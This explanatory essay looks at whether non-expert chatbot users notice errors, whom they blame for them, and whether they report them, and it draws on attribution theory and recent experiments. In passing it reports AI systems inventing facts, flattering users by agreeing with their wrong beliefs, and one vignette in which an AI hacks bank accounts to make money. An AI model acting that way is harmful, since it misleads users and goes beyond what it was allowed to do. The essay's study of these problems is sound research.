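# How non-expert users explain away AI errors, and whether they can help oversee AI

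## User oversight and the steps from an AI error to a correction

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), a small study, ChatGPT gave one participant six steps for making a shape zigzag down a PowerPoint slide. The fifth step was to scroll down a list of motion paths and select the zigzag option, but the list has no such option. Someone new to PowerPoint might reread the list, try a neighbouring menu and give up, convinced that they just cannot use the program. Novices in the study were quick to blame themselves for problems like this.

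User oversight is the idea that people who use an AI system can help keep it in check by complaining about the errors they run into, so that a developer or regulator can correct them. The PowerPoint novice ran into an error but did not contribute to oversight, because they never thought of it as ChatGPT's error. The novice is a non-expert user, meaning someone who uses an AI system for a task they could not reliably judge themselves, whatever their skill elsewhere. A heart surgeon asking about PowerPoint may well be one too. The missing menu option is a hallucination, which is content that a model invents and presents as fact.

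Many people are in the novice's position at least some of the time. ChatGPT alone has 1.2 billion active users, according to OpenAI figures in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. No developer could hire enough people to read everything those users read, so if users don't catch an error in an ordinary conversation, quite possibly no human will.

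The stakes also rise when the system acts as well as answers. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user lets them access. In December 2026 OpenAI extended them from subscribers paying $100 a month to those paying $20 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Meta's rival agent, Muse, can also access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). Unsubscribing from email lists is one of the everyday tasks on which OpenAI measures its agents. Unsubscribing from the wrong list would be a silent error, one that produces no visible sign of failure when it occurs. The user would find out weeks later, if at all, when something like a school newsletter failed to arrive.

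Developers rely on feedback from users. They collect ratings (the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer) and complaints, and they sometimes work with chosen users before a wider release. Forlini reports that OpenAI told reporters its $100-a-month subscribers had helped it make Dots more reliable, and described them as power users and eager early adopters. Such people may not run into the same problems as novices, or describe them in the same way. But someone can know ChatGPT well without knowing tax law, so many power users are non-expert users when they ask about tax.

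### Users, raters, reviewers and evaluators

"Human feedback" comes from several groups of people who do very different jobs. Paid raters follow written instructions to score or compare a model's answers for the developer or one of its contractors, and the developer uses their scores to train and test models. A rater may know no more about PowerPoint than the novice does, but raters have instructions to look for faults, and they fill in a form about the answer, not about their competence.

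Professional reviewers check AI output in their own field as part of their work. For example, a radiologist might review a scan that software has already marked, or a lawyer might review an AI-written draft. They can usually tell whether the output is correct if they check it, and they are responsible for the result. Outside evaluators work independently of the developer. They give a system tasks with known answers, or try to make it fail, and then report their findings to the developer, a government or the public.

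An ordinary user has none of this. They have their own task to finish, they see only a handful of outputs, nobody pays them to find faults, and they often asked the chatbot because they did not know the answer. But users have two advantages over an evaluator. They bring a wide variety of real tasks, including ones that no test designer thought of, and they find out what happens when they follow the advice. A rater without PowerPoint open might well pass the zigzag answer as clear and helpful, while a novice who tries to follow it discovers that the option is missing.

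These are roles, and one person moves between them in a day. People with expertise also don't always use it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole in it, despite knowing enough to reject it. This is overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues also count handing over a task that one should have kept. They stress that overreliance is a behavior, whereas trust is a state of mind. People can therefore overrely on an answer without fully trusting it, as when someone in a hurry accepts a wrong answer they only half believe.

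### Attribution theory

The novice knew that something had failed but picked the wrong cause. Psychologists call a person's judgement of what caused an outcome an attribution, and have studied attributions since Fritz Heider's 1958 book *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations*. Heider held that ordinary people are "naive psychologists" (a phrase quoted in *50 Years of Attribution Research*) with working theories of why things happen. He thought the basic division in those theories was between "factors within the person and factors within the environment".

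Bernard Weiner turned this into a scheme with three dimensions. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, tells how it grew. A first version, from 1971, sorted the usual explanations of success and failure by locus (is the cause inside the person or outside?) and stability (does it last?). Ability was internal and stable, effort internal and unstable, the difficulty of the task external and stable, luck external and unstable. Then it became clear that effort and tiredness, both internal and both changeable, differ in an important way, since people can decide to try harder and cannot decide to be less tired. So the scheme gained controllability. Here is how some of the novice's possible explanations would fall:

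| Explanation | Locus | Stability | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I worded the question badly" | internal | unstable | the user |
| "I have no head for software" | internal | stable | nobody |
| "ChatGPT invents menu options" | external | stable | OpenAI |
| "It was a one-off glitch" | external | unstable | nobody |
| "My copy of PowerPoint is too old" | external | stable | the user, by updating |

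People will disagree about some of these cells. For example, someone who thinks anyone can learn software would call their own incompetence unstable. Weiner (2018) allows for such disagreements.

Locus is the dimension that most obviously matters for oversight. Users who blame their wording or their lack of skill with software for an error the system made are blaming themselves. A user who instead blames an old copy of PowerPoint makes an external attribution, but still places no blame on the chatbot.

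Niels and Janneck (2017), in *The Influence of Computer-Related Attributions on System Evaluation in Usability Testing*, had 74 people try games, websites, a journey planner and other software, then rate the cause of a breakdown on a seven-point scale from "I am to blame" to "the system is to blame". The average was 4.19, barely on the system's side of the midpoint. For successes it was 4.65. If anything, these users gave the software more credit for successes than blame for failures. This is the reverse of the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for success and blame something else for failure, though the gap is small and the answers varied a lot. The participants were also experienced computer users who rated their own skills highly, and none of the software was a chatbot like today's, so the results are weak evidence of how novices treat ChatGPT.

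People's expectations after a failure depend on how stable, or lasting, they think its cause is. After guessing a coin toss wrong, people hardly change their estimate of their chances, because luck does not last; after failing at a task of skill, they lower it. Earlier psychologists attributed this difference to locus, since skill is internal and luck external. Weiner argues that expectations instead depend on how lasting the cause seems, regardless of its locus. A chatbot user may therefore blame the system for an error and still trust its next answer just as much, if they think the error was a glitch. An explanation that admits that the output was wrong or did not work, but leaves trust in the system intact, is an excuse. Perhaps the most natural excuse is that the error was a one-off, which is sometimes true.

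Whether users complain about an error depends partly on whether they think someone could have prevented it. Weiner points out that a cause may be controllable by one person but not another: a student cannot control a teacher's unfairness, but the teacher can. People mostly get angry and assign blame only when they think that someone could have done otherwise. By that logic, a user who believes that OpenAI could have prevented the zigzag answer has a reason to report it. A user who thinks that chatbots just make things up now and then has no such reason, even after noticing the error and correctly attributing it to the chatbot. Niels and Janneck found that their participants mostly rated the causes of breakdowns as controllable, but the questionnaire item did not specify by whom, so we cannot tell whether participants had themselves or the designers in mind.

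Researchers who study computer use often add a fourth dimension, globality, which is how widely a cause applies. The novice who blames ChatGPT might stop trusting it about menus, about software, or about everything. Only the last would make them more careful when they next ask about a medicine.

Harold Kelley, another founder of the field, proposed that people choose among possible causes by looking for what varies along with the outcome. They ask whether the same thing happens to other people, whether it happens to them with other tools, and whether it happens every time. A user working alone can sometimes answer the last two questions by experiment. They can rarely answer the first, because chats are private and a novice doesn't know whether other people are looking for the same menu option.

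Without that information, the novice relies on what they know for certain, which is that they are new to PowerPoint. Their inexperience would be enough to explain why they are stuck, so they have less reason to suspect that the chatbot invented the menu option, even though that would also be enough. This is explaining away: letting one cause account for a failure so that another seems less likely. The reasoning is sensible in form, since beginners often do overlook menu options, but it misleads when users overestimate how often they are the problem or underestimate how often the chatbot is.

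People look for causes chiefly when an outcome is both bad and unexpected, a finding that Weiner counts among the replicable results of attribution research. A user who doesn't notice an error therefore has no failure to explain. If ChatGPT had given the novice a wrong Excel formula that returned a plausible number, the novice would have pasted the number into a report and moved on. Beginners may also search less for causes because they expect to struggle. A dead end that surprises a PowerPoint trainer may seem normal to a beginner.

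Weiner's scheme came mainly from research on exams, sport and other tests of ability, where people attributed the result either to themselves or to the task. Extending it to a machine that answers in confident prose is reasonable, but there is little direct evidence on how people using current chatbots assign blame.

### The detection chain

For a user's experience to correct anything, several things have to happen in order. The user notices that something is wrong, attributes it to the system, and reports it, and then somebody acts on the report. Call this sequence the detection chain. The user's part of it can go into a formula:

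P(error is reported) = P(notice something is wrong) × P(attribute it to the system, given noticing) × P(report it, given both)

To see how it behaves, take some invented values. Say that users notice 40% of the errors they meet, that they pin half of those on the system, and that they report a tenth of what they pin on it. Then

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.02

and 2% of errors lead to a report. Out of 1,000 errors, users miss 600 outright, put 200 down to something else, keep another 180 to themselves and report 20.

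With these numbers, reporting limits the total most because it has the lowest pass rate, although few errors are left to lose by that step. If users reported every error they already notice and blame on the system, reports would rise from 20 to 200. If they instead noticed every error and nothing else changed, reports would rise only to 50, even though noticing, the first step, is where the most errors are lost. The real values might be quite different, which would change the advice.

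The chain is a way to organise the steps, not an established model. Multiplying the probabilities is valid as long as a report requires the two steps before it. That condition is disputable, because a frustrated user may press thumbs-down, which is a report of sorts, while still half suspecting their own prompt. The formula also leaves out false alarms, where a user reports a correct answer as wrong. Multiplying a noticing rate from one experiment by a reporting rate from another would be a mistake, because each probability has to describe the same errors and the users who got past the previous step. People who notice an error in a legal citation, for example, are not a random sample of people, so a reporting rate measured in another group may not apply to them.

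Paid raters skip most of the steps between an AI error and its correction. They already know that they are judging the AI's answer, and filling in the form reports any error, so almost all they have to do is notice it. An ordinary user's rating is harder to interpret. In tests by Niels and Janneck, where participants placed the blame for a breakdown was not significantly related to how they rated the software on any of six scales, across the whole group. A sample of 70 could easily miss a weak relationship, but developers should be cautious about treating a middling score as evidence of who or what the user blamed.

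The steps from error to correction also affect how to interpret any collection of known failures. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. The number of overreliance incidents rose as AI spread, while their share of the total stayed steady over a decade. Every entry in the database is an error that someone noticed, blamed at least partly on an AI system, and reported, so errors that users explained away are missing. A rise in entries could come from more errors, more users or more willingness to report.

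After a user reports an error, someone at the developer or the regulator still has to pick the report out from a mass of others, many of them vague or mistaken, work out what went wrong in the system, and change something. A complaint such as "It told me to click on something that isn't there" is useful only if the conversation comes with it.

Even a 2% reporting rate may be enough, since many users may meet the same error and a developer may need to hear of it only once. Distributed oversight relies on this by having many ordinary users, who each see a few of a system's outputs, find and report its errors between them. It works best when users miss errors for different reasons, so that one person catches what another misses. Adding users helps little when misses are correlated, meaning that many users miss the same error for the same reason. For example, if every beginner who looks for the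 zigzag option decides that they are bad at PowerPoint, OpenAI won't hear about the error from any of them, however many there are.

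## How users notice or miss an error

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to summarise one of Illingworth's own research papers. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper is about poetry workshops with two community groups and contains no memory test and no 27% figure. Illingworth admits that if someone else had written the paper, there would have been no way to tell from the summary that anything was wrong.

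The novice hunting for a zigzag option in PowerPoint knows that something has gone wrong, so a better complaint form might help them. It would not help someone who believes the 27% figure and repeats it to a friend, because that person doesn't know of any failure to report.

Most experiments can't fully separate noticing an error from acting on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research relevant to chatbots that a company, hospital or employer offers to the public. It distinguishes scepticism (the user recognises that an answer may be wrong), verification (the user checks it) and reliance (the answer affects what the user decides). All 18 studies in its table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. So an error counted as "missed" in this research is often just one that the user accepted,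 and some of those users may have had doubts.

### What can alert a user

Illingworth noticed the error because it contradicted something they already knew. This may be how people catch most AI errors in question-answering tasks. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered hard factual questions better than either people or the model did alone. The researchers credited strategies such as cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reexamined the transcripts and found that participants did best on questions where they sent the model no messages at all. They sent an average of 4.5 messages for questions they got right and 5.6 for those they got wrong. Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that talking to the model reduced accuracy. But it fits a much simpler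 strategy than cross-examination, in which people answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise defer to the model.

That strategy can look like good oversight when it isn't. Suppose that a user knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and that the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the user knows. Together they get

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.825

or 82.5% right, which beats both of them. Yet the user catches only the errors that fall within what they already know, which is 30% of them. If models improve mainly on the questions that many people can answer, that share will fall. And for a non-expert user it is low to begin with.

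Users need less knowledge to notice a visible failure. The PowerPoint novice knew almost nothing about the program and could still see that an option was missing. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five, so people do respond to errors they can see. But these errors were unusually easy to see, because participants were given a sketch of the intended diagram for comparison and a summary of the results at the end. Few everyday tasks provide a correct answer for comparison, and AI-written code can run normally with a security hole in it.

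Anthis and colleagues also expected errors on the simplest diagrams to discourage people more than errors on complicated ones. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complicated ones, which is not a significant difference. Perhaps people don't treat an error on an easy task as much of a warning about harder ones.

### Checking against other sources

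An outside source can make up for knowledge the user lacks. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, read a long answer by GPT-4 (an OpenAI model from 2023), researched the question online and then estimated again. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the work, reports that participants knew the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

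Participants' research made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Half of them also received questions from the model to guide their research, but this gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues connect the result to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who has just read a persuasive paragraph about contract law will tend to look for passages that support it, and a non-lawyer can easily find one that seems to. Some extra confidence was reasonable because the model was usually right, but research that was good at finding errors should have lowered confidence in the wrong answers. The participants were paid and their whole task was to judge the answers, so an ordinary user in a hurry may well do worse.

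Many users don't check a chatbot's answers at all. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Whether they checked depended mainly on the person, including how much they already trusted chatbots, and much less on the answer.

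Participants who consulted another AI tool were more accurate, but those who visited more ordinary web pages were not. This doesn't show that web searches are useless, because a second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's error, and Yazan and colleagues had deliberately chosen wrong answers that were common in misleading search results. For example, one question asked which individual man-eating animal has caused the most deaths. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito, and a hasty search for the world's deadliest animal could easily lead to the same mistake.

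### Fluency and agreement

Signs of trouble are easier to miss when an answer is well written. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rate an eloquent AI system that gives incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gives correct answers (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*). This suggests that good prose can make up for being wrong, although users may still care about accuracy and might rate an eloquent and correct system higher still. That is a problem for detecting errors, because current chatbots write fluently whether or not they are right.

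Conversation doesn't reliably expose falsehoods either. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers had instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory. The model moved average belief substantially in both directions, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the misleading model as more informative than the debunking one, and afterwards reported more trust in AI. A later correction reversed the misleading model's effect on belief.

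*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest numbers on whether readers notice errors in AI reasoning. The researchers showed each of 800 online workers a picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI-written chain of reasoning about it, and a verdict that the conduct was acceptable or unacceptable. Some chains were sound, but the researchers had edited others to leave out a necessary step, contradict an earlier statement or add an invented detail. Each participant said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

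| Reasoning | Said it had an error | Average agreement | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row matters for reading the others. If about 15% of people find fault with sound reasoning, then some of the 39% who objected to a missing step were probably objecting to something else. A rough correction is to subtract the false alarms and divide by the share of people who don't raise them:

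(0.394 − 0.155) / (1 − 0.155) ≈ 0.28

On that estimate, only 28% really spotted the missing step, compared with 63% for contradictions and 60% for invented details. Missing steps are hard to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong, so the reader has to work out what should be there. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in unedited reasoning from six models.

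Trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). People who agreed more were also less likely to report an error, but this correlation was much weaker (−0.29). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people scrutinise reasoning less when they like its conclusion. That is plausible, but noticing a flaw in the reasoning could also lead people to reject the verdict.

A confident tone, with words like "definitely" and "obvious", made participants less likely to report an error but hardly changed their agreement or trust. It multiplied the odds of reporting one by about 0.61 compared with a neutral tone, which would lower a two-in-three chance to about 55%. Asking people whether a text contains an error alerts them to the possibility, and nobody asks chatbot users that question before they act on an answer. Park and colleagues therefore seem too generous in regarding their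 error question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny under conditions like ordinary use.

A friendly style can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues found that participants agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, using emojis and opening with "Amazing question!" McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a similar result for more conversational chatbots. But Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, found that politeness made people less susceptible.

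Training a chatbot to be warmer can also make its answers less accurate. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) reports that warmer models made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors on tasks such as giving medical advice and were about 40% more likely to agree with a user's incorrect belief. When the chatbot agrees, the user sees no contradiction that might reveal the error.

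### Earlier successes and automation bias

People who have seen a system succeed many times have good reason to expect it to succeed again. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to information that contradicts it. Psychologists studied it in other automated aids long before chatbots. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) summarises two of the standard works. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) describe how people scrutinise an aid less as they trust it more. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people make fewer commission errors, in which they follow a recommendation despite evidence against it, when they are accountable for accuracy. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Recchia and colleagues, found that mental load makes automation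 bias worse.

The word "bias" makes this sound like a plain mistake, but a sensible user should also take their own doubts less seriously as a system gets better. Suppose that a user feels doubt about two thirds of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. These rates are close to what Park and colleagues found for invented details and sound reasoning, but here they are only an illustration. Out of 1,000 answers from a system that is right 95% of the time, 50 are wrong, and the user doubts about 33 of them. The user also doubts about 142 of the 950 right ones. So

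P(answer is wrong | user doubts it) = 33 / (33 + 142) ≈ 0.19

and a user who dismisses a doubt is right four times out of five. With a system that is right only 75% of the time, the same doubt would be justified 60% of the time. At 99% it would be justified 4% of the time. The user's ability to tell right from wrong is the same in all three cases, but the better the system, the more reasonable it is to ignore the feeling that something is off. The cost is that the remaining errors get through.

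This reasoning depends on users knowing how reliable the system is on the current task. Someone who has used a chatbot to write a hundred good emails has learned little about how reliable it is on tax law.

### Wrong advice and confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues studied what happens when users don't know that the advice they get is nearly always wrong. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it almost always got these questions wrong.

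In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. The second experiment found 44% and 3%. The third also asked participants how confident they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, and offered some of them 10 cents for each correct answer and a 10-cent loss for each wrong one:

| Condition | Declined to answer | Correct | Wrong | Average confidence |
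|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 55% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 89% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 46% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 81% | 73.5 |

Without money at stake, people with AI access were about a third as likely to be correct as people without it, and two and a half times as confident. Putting money at stake helped a little, in that people with access consulted the model less often and got more answers right, but they were still far more confident than people without it.

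Across the experiments without money, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the model's advice displaced about two thirds of the correct answers that people would otherwise have given. Filling gaps in people's knowledge with wrong answers would not by itself have caused this drop. Some of the displaced answers would have been lucky guesses, but some participants presumably remembered the film and gave up a correct memory for a wrong answer. Illingworth was alerted by a contradiction with existing knowledge, but such contradictions often fail to alert people who have only a vague recollection.

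Participants were misled even by advice they hadn't asked for. In the last experiment, the model's answer appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in search engines. With no money at stake, participants declined to answer 1% of questions, compared with 35% when there was no AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the tool was unreliable, but participants had no way of knowing that, and nobody told them after each question whether they had been right. Someone who knows that chatbots are usually good at trivia might reasonably defer to one on a question about a turtle in an animated film. Stronger models, including GPT-5.5, got most of these questions right when the researchers tried them. No one has tested whether people would decline to answer just as rarely with a mostly accurate model. Whether the deference was reasonable matters little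 for oversight, because the errors went unnoticed either way.

People with some training in a subject can still be misled by wrong advice. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

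### Users who doubt correct answers

People can also make the opposite mistake, underreliance, which means rejecting a correct AI output. Underreliance is common with advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, when averaging the two opinions would usually be more accurate. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes new research in which people also made less use of good advice than they could have.

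Some participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected also look cautious. Someone who has seen a tool succeed nine times out of ten, and expects the same again, should be willing to pay up to 45 cents for a chance at 50 cents, but the average bid was 27 cents. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have doubted their own ability to use it.

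An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues shows how both mistakes can occur together. They had 192 people answer difficult two-choice questions with a model's help. The model alone got 75% right, but people who simply chatted with it got 69%, so they would have done better to copy its answers. Let *a* be the share of the model's right answers that people overrode, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that they corrected. Then

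0.75 × (1 − a) + 0.25 × b = 0.69

If users corrected a fifth of the model's errors, for example, they must also have overridden about 15% of its right answers, or roughly two right answers for every error they fixed. This assumes that the model gave the same answers in conversation as it did alone, which may not be quite true.

It's unclear how far any of this applies to the chatbots that organisations offer to the public. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established whether people scrutinise these chatbots less than they scrutinise search engines or other ordinary sources. An airline's name on a chatbot might reassure customers, or it might make them more wary if they have had bad service from that airline.

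Underreliance may protect a user from some bad answers, but it contributes little to oversight. Someone who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will reject all of its errors but can't tell which answers are wrong. Even users with some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones would send many mistaken complaints if they reported every doubt. In the example of a system that is right 95% of the time, the developer would receive more than four complaints about correct answers for every one about a wrong answer.

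## How users decide between blaming themselves and blaming the system

Many people blame themselves when a new machine doesn't work. *Equipment malfunctions and attribution of causality* (2000) reports a telephone survey that asked 600 Florida residents why a new piece of equipment would malfunction. Of these, 71% attributed the problem to their own inability to work the equipment properly, and 24% to the machine. Older people and people with high incomes were more likely to blame themselves, while people with middle incomes were more likely to blame the machine.

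The survey is old and was about equipment in general. It recorded what people told an interviewer, which may not be what they would think when a machine failed. It also doesn't show that the 71% were wrong. Most new machines work, and people often press a wrong button the first time they use one. When the user is at fault, there is no system error to report.

### Novices using GPT-4

The most direct evidence about chatbots comes from the study with the missing zigzag option, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*. Anjali Khurana, Hari Subramonyam and Parmit Chilana recruited 16 people with little or no knowledge of machine learning, mainly through university mailing lists. Ten had used ChatGPT, but never for tasks like these, and seven often used PowerPoint and Excel.

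Each participant did four tasks, such as building an animated project timeline or fitting a linear regression to sales figures. They did two with a copy of ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and two with SoftAIBot, an assistant the researchers made by giving GPT-4 passages from the software's documentation. SoftAIBot also suggested improvements to each prompt. Participants thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

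None of the participants finished a task, which gave them plenty of failures to explain. The researchers had chosen complicated tasks on purpose, so this doesn't mean that chatbots are useless for PowerPoint.

| | ChatGPT | SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the PowerPoint advice, as rated by the researchers | 37.5% | 64.4% |
| Accuracy of the Excel advice, as rated by the researchers | 45% | 65.7% |
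| Average share of the PowerPoint tasks completed | 35% | 45% |
| Average share of the Excel tasks completed | 40% | 55% |
| Participants who thought the PowerPoint advice was accurate | 8 of 16 | 12 of 16 |

SoftAIBot's advice was significantly more accurate than ChatGPT's, but participants did not make significantly more progress with it or rate it as significantly more accurate. Half of them thought ChatGPT's PowerPoint advice was accurate, although the researchers scored its accuracy at 37.5%.

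Participants blamed themselves for difficulty with wording their requests and with carrying out the assistant's instructions. Eleven struggled to describe what they wanted because they didn't know the software's own terms, and the researchers write that participants frequently blamed themselves for this. One had used words like "flip" and "move", and couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the prompt, the computer or the answer. One participant who had trouble with the instructions thought that the assistant might well be giving the correct step, and that someone who used Excel more often would know how to apply it.

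When the advice was wrong, ten of the 16 participants couldn't match it to the menus and functions in front of them. They came away with a mistaken idea of how the software was laid out, and felt it was their job to make the instructions work. The participant looking for the zigzag option wondered why the burden of finding it fell on them, but also told the researchers, "I [will] doubt myself before doubting AI". Only three participants recognised that a language model doesn't always give factual information.

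Six participants guessed that the assistant was describing a different version of the software. The paper reports this guess mainly in cases where the advice was accurate but participants still couldn't find the right button, rather than where the assistant had invented menu options. The guess was sensible, because software companies do move their menus.

This is weak evidence for a general claim about chatbot users. Khurana and colleagues don't count how many participants blamed themselves, so "ten of 16" is not a rate of self-blame. They also don't always say whether the advice was wrong when a participant took the blame, and some participants were probably right to blame themselves. Nine of the 16 also began to doubt ChatGPT's credibility, so self-blame was not the only reaction. Having a researcher watch can also make people feel that their competence is being tested, even though the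 researchers told participants that it wasn't. No one seems to have repeated the study with a newer model, so we don't know whether users of current chatbots blame themselves as readily.

### Experiments on blaming computers

Because of the self-serving bias, psychologists would normally expect people to blame the computer for a failure. *Are Computers Scapegoats* (Moon and Nass, 1998) tested when this happens. Eighty people worked with a computer whose "personality" was either similar to their own or different from it. After a failure, people with a similar computer were less likely to blame it, and more likely to blame themselves, than people with a dissimilar one. After a success, they were more likely to credit the computer.

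Moon and Nass also varied how much control participants had over the outcome. Participants with more control held themselves more responsible for both successes and failures. This matters for chatbots because writing the prompt gives users a lot of apparent control over the answer.

Moon later found, in *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003), that confiding in a computer can also weaken the bias. People who had disclosed personal things to a computer became less inclined to blame it when something went wrong. *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026), a critique of humanlike chatbots, cites the paper. If the effect carries over to chatbots, someone who has spent months telling one about their divorce might be slow to blame it for bad pension advice. But current chatbots respond to personal disclosures much better than computers did in 2003, so the effect could be stronger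 or weaker now.

Other experiments cast doubt on how consistently people show a self-serving bias towards computers. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, studied people who used the interactive helpers in Microsoft software. These people did not always credit themselves for success and blame the helper for failure, and their attributions depended on what kind of support the helper gave. *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (2007) reports similar results for 202 users of Microsoft Office, and also that users blamed a helper more for failures when it acted more autonomously.

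Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app introduced as an intelligent teammate. They then told each student a randomly assigned rank, either first or 68th out of 74 players. Students who "lost" did not attribute the result significantly more to the app, or significantly less to themselves, than students who "won". However, the sample was small and the questions were only loosely about blame. Attribution to the app, for example, meant agreeing that it "deliberately acted in the given way".

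Differences between users may help explain these mixed results. Among the treasure hunters, less sociable students were more likely to credit themselves for a win than to blame themselves for a loss, while very sociable students showed little of this pattern or reversed it. Johnson, Veltri and Thatcher (2015), in *Beliefs and Attributions toward Computing Technology*, found in an experiment with 152 people that social cues in an interface change how a user's personality and beliefs about computers relate to their attributions. So users of the same friendly chatbot might differ in whether they blame it or themselves.

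### Experiments on blaming AI

Recent experiments on AI have mostly asked people to judge situations they weren't involved in. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. Fifty people rated how much the AI and the user were each to blame, from 0 to 100. The average rating was 78 for the AI and 45 for the user.

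In a second experiment they changed who had decided what:

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and told the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the method | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI more than the user only when the AI had chosen the method. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than an AI that had made the same contribution. Adding the system's developer to the story made participants see the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause, and they saw the developer as an important one. This suggests that reminding users that a company built the chatbot might reduce self-blame, although no one in the experiment was judging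 themselves.

Other people hesitate to hold an AI system at fault at all. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each juror judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault in at least one case.

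The researchers then told jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had begun with identical figures in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| First juror, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
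| Third juror, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

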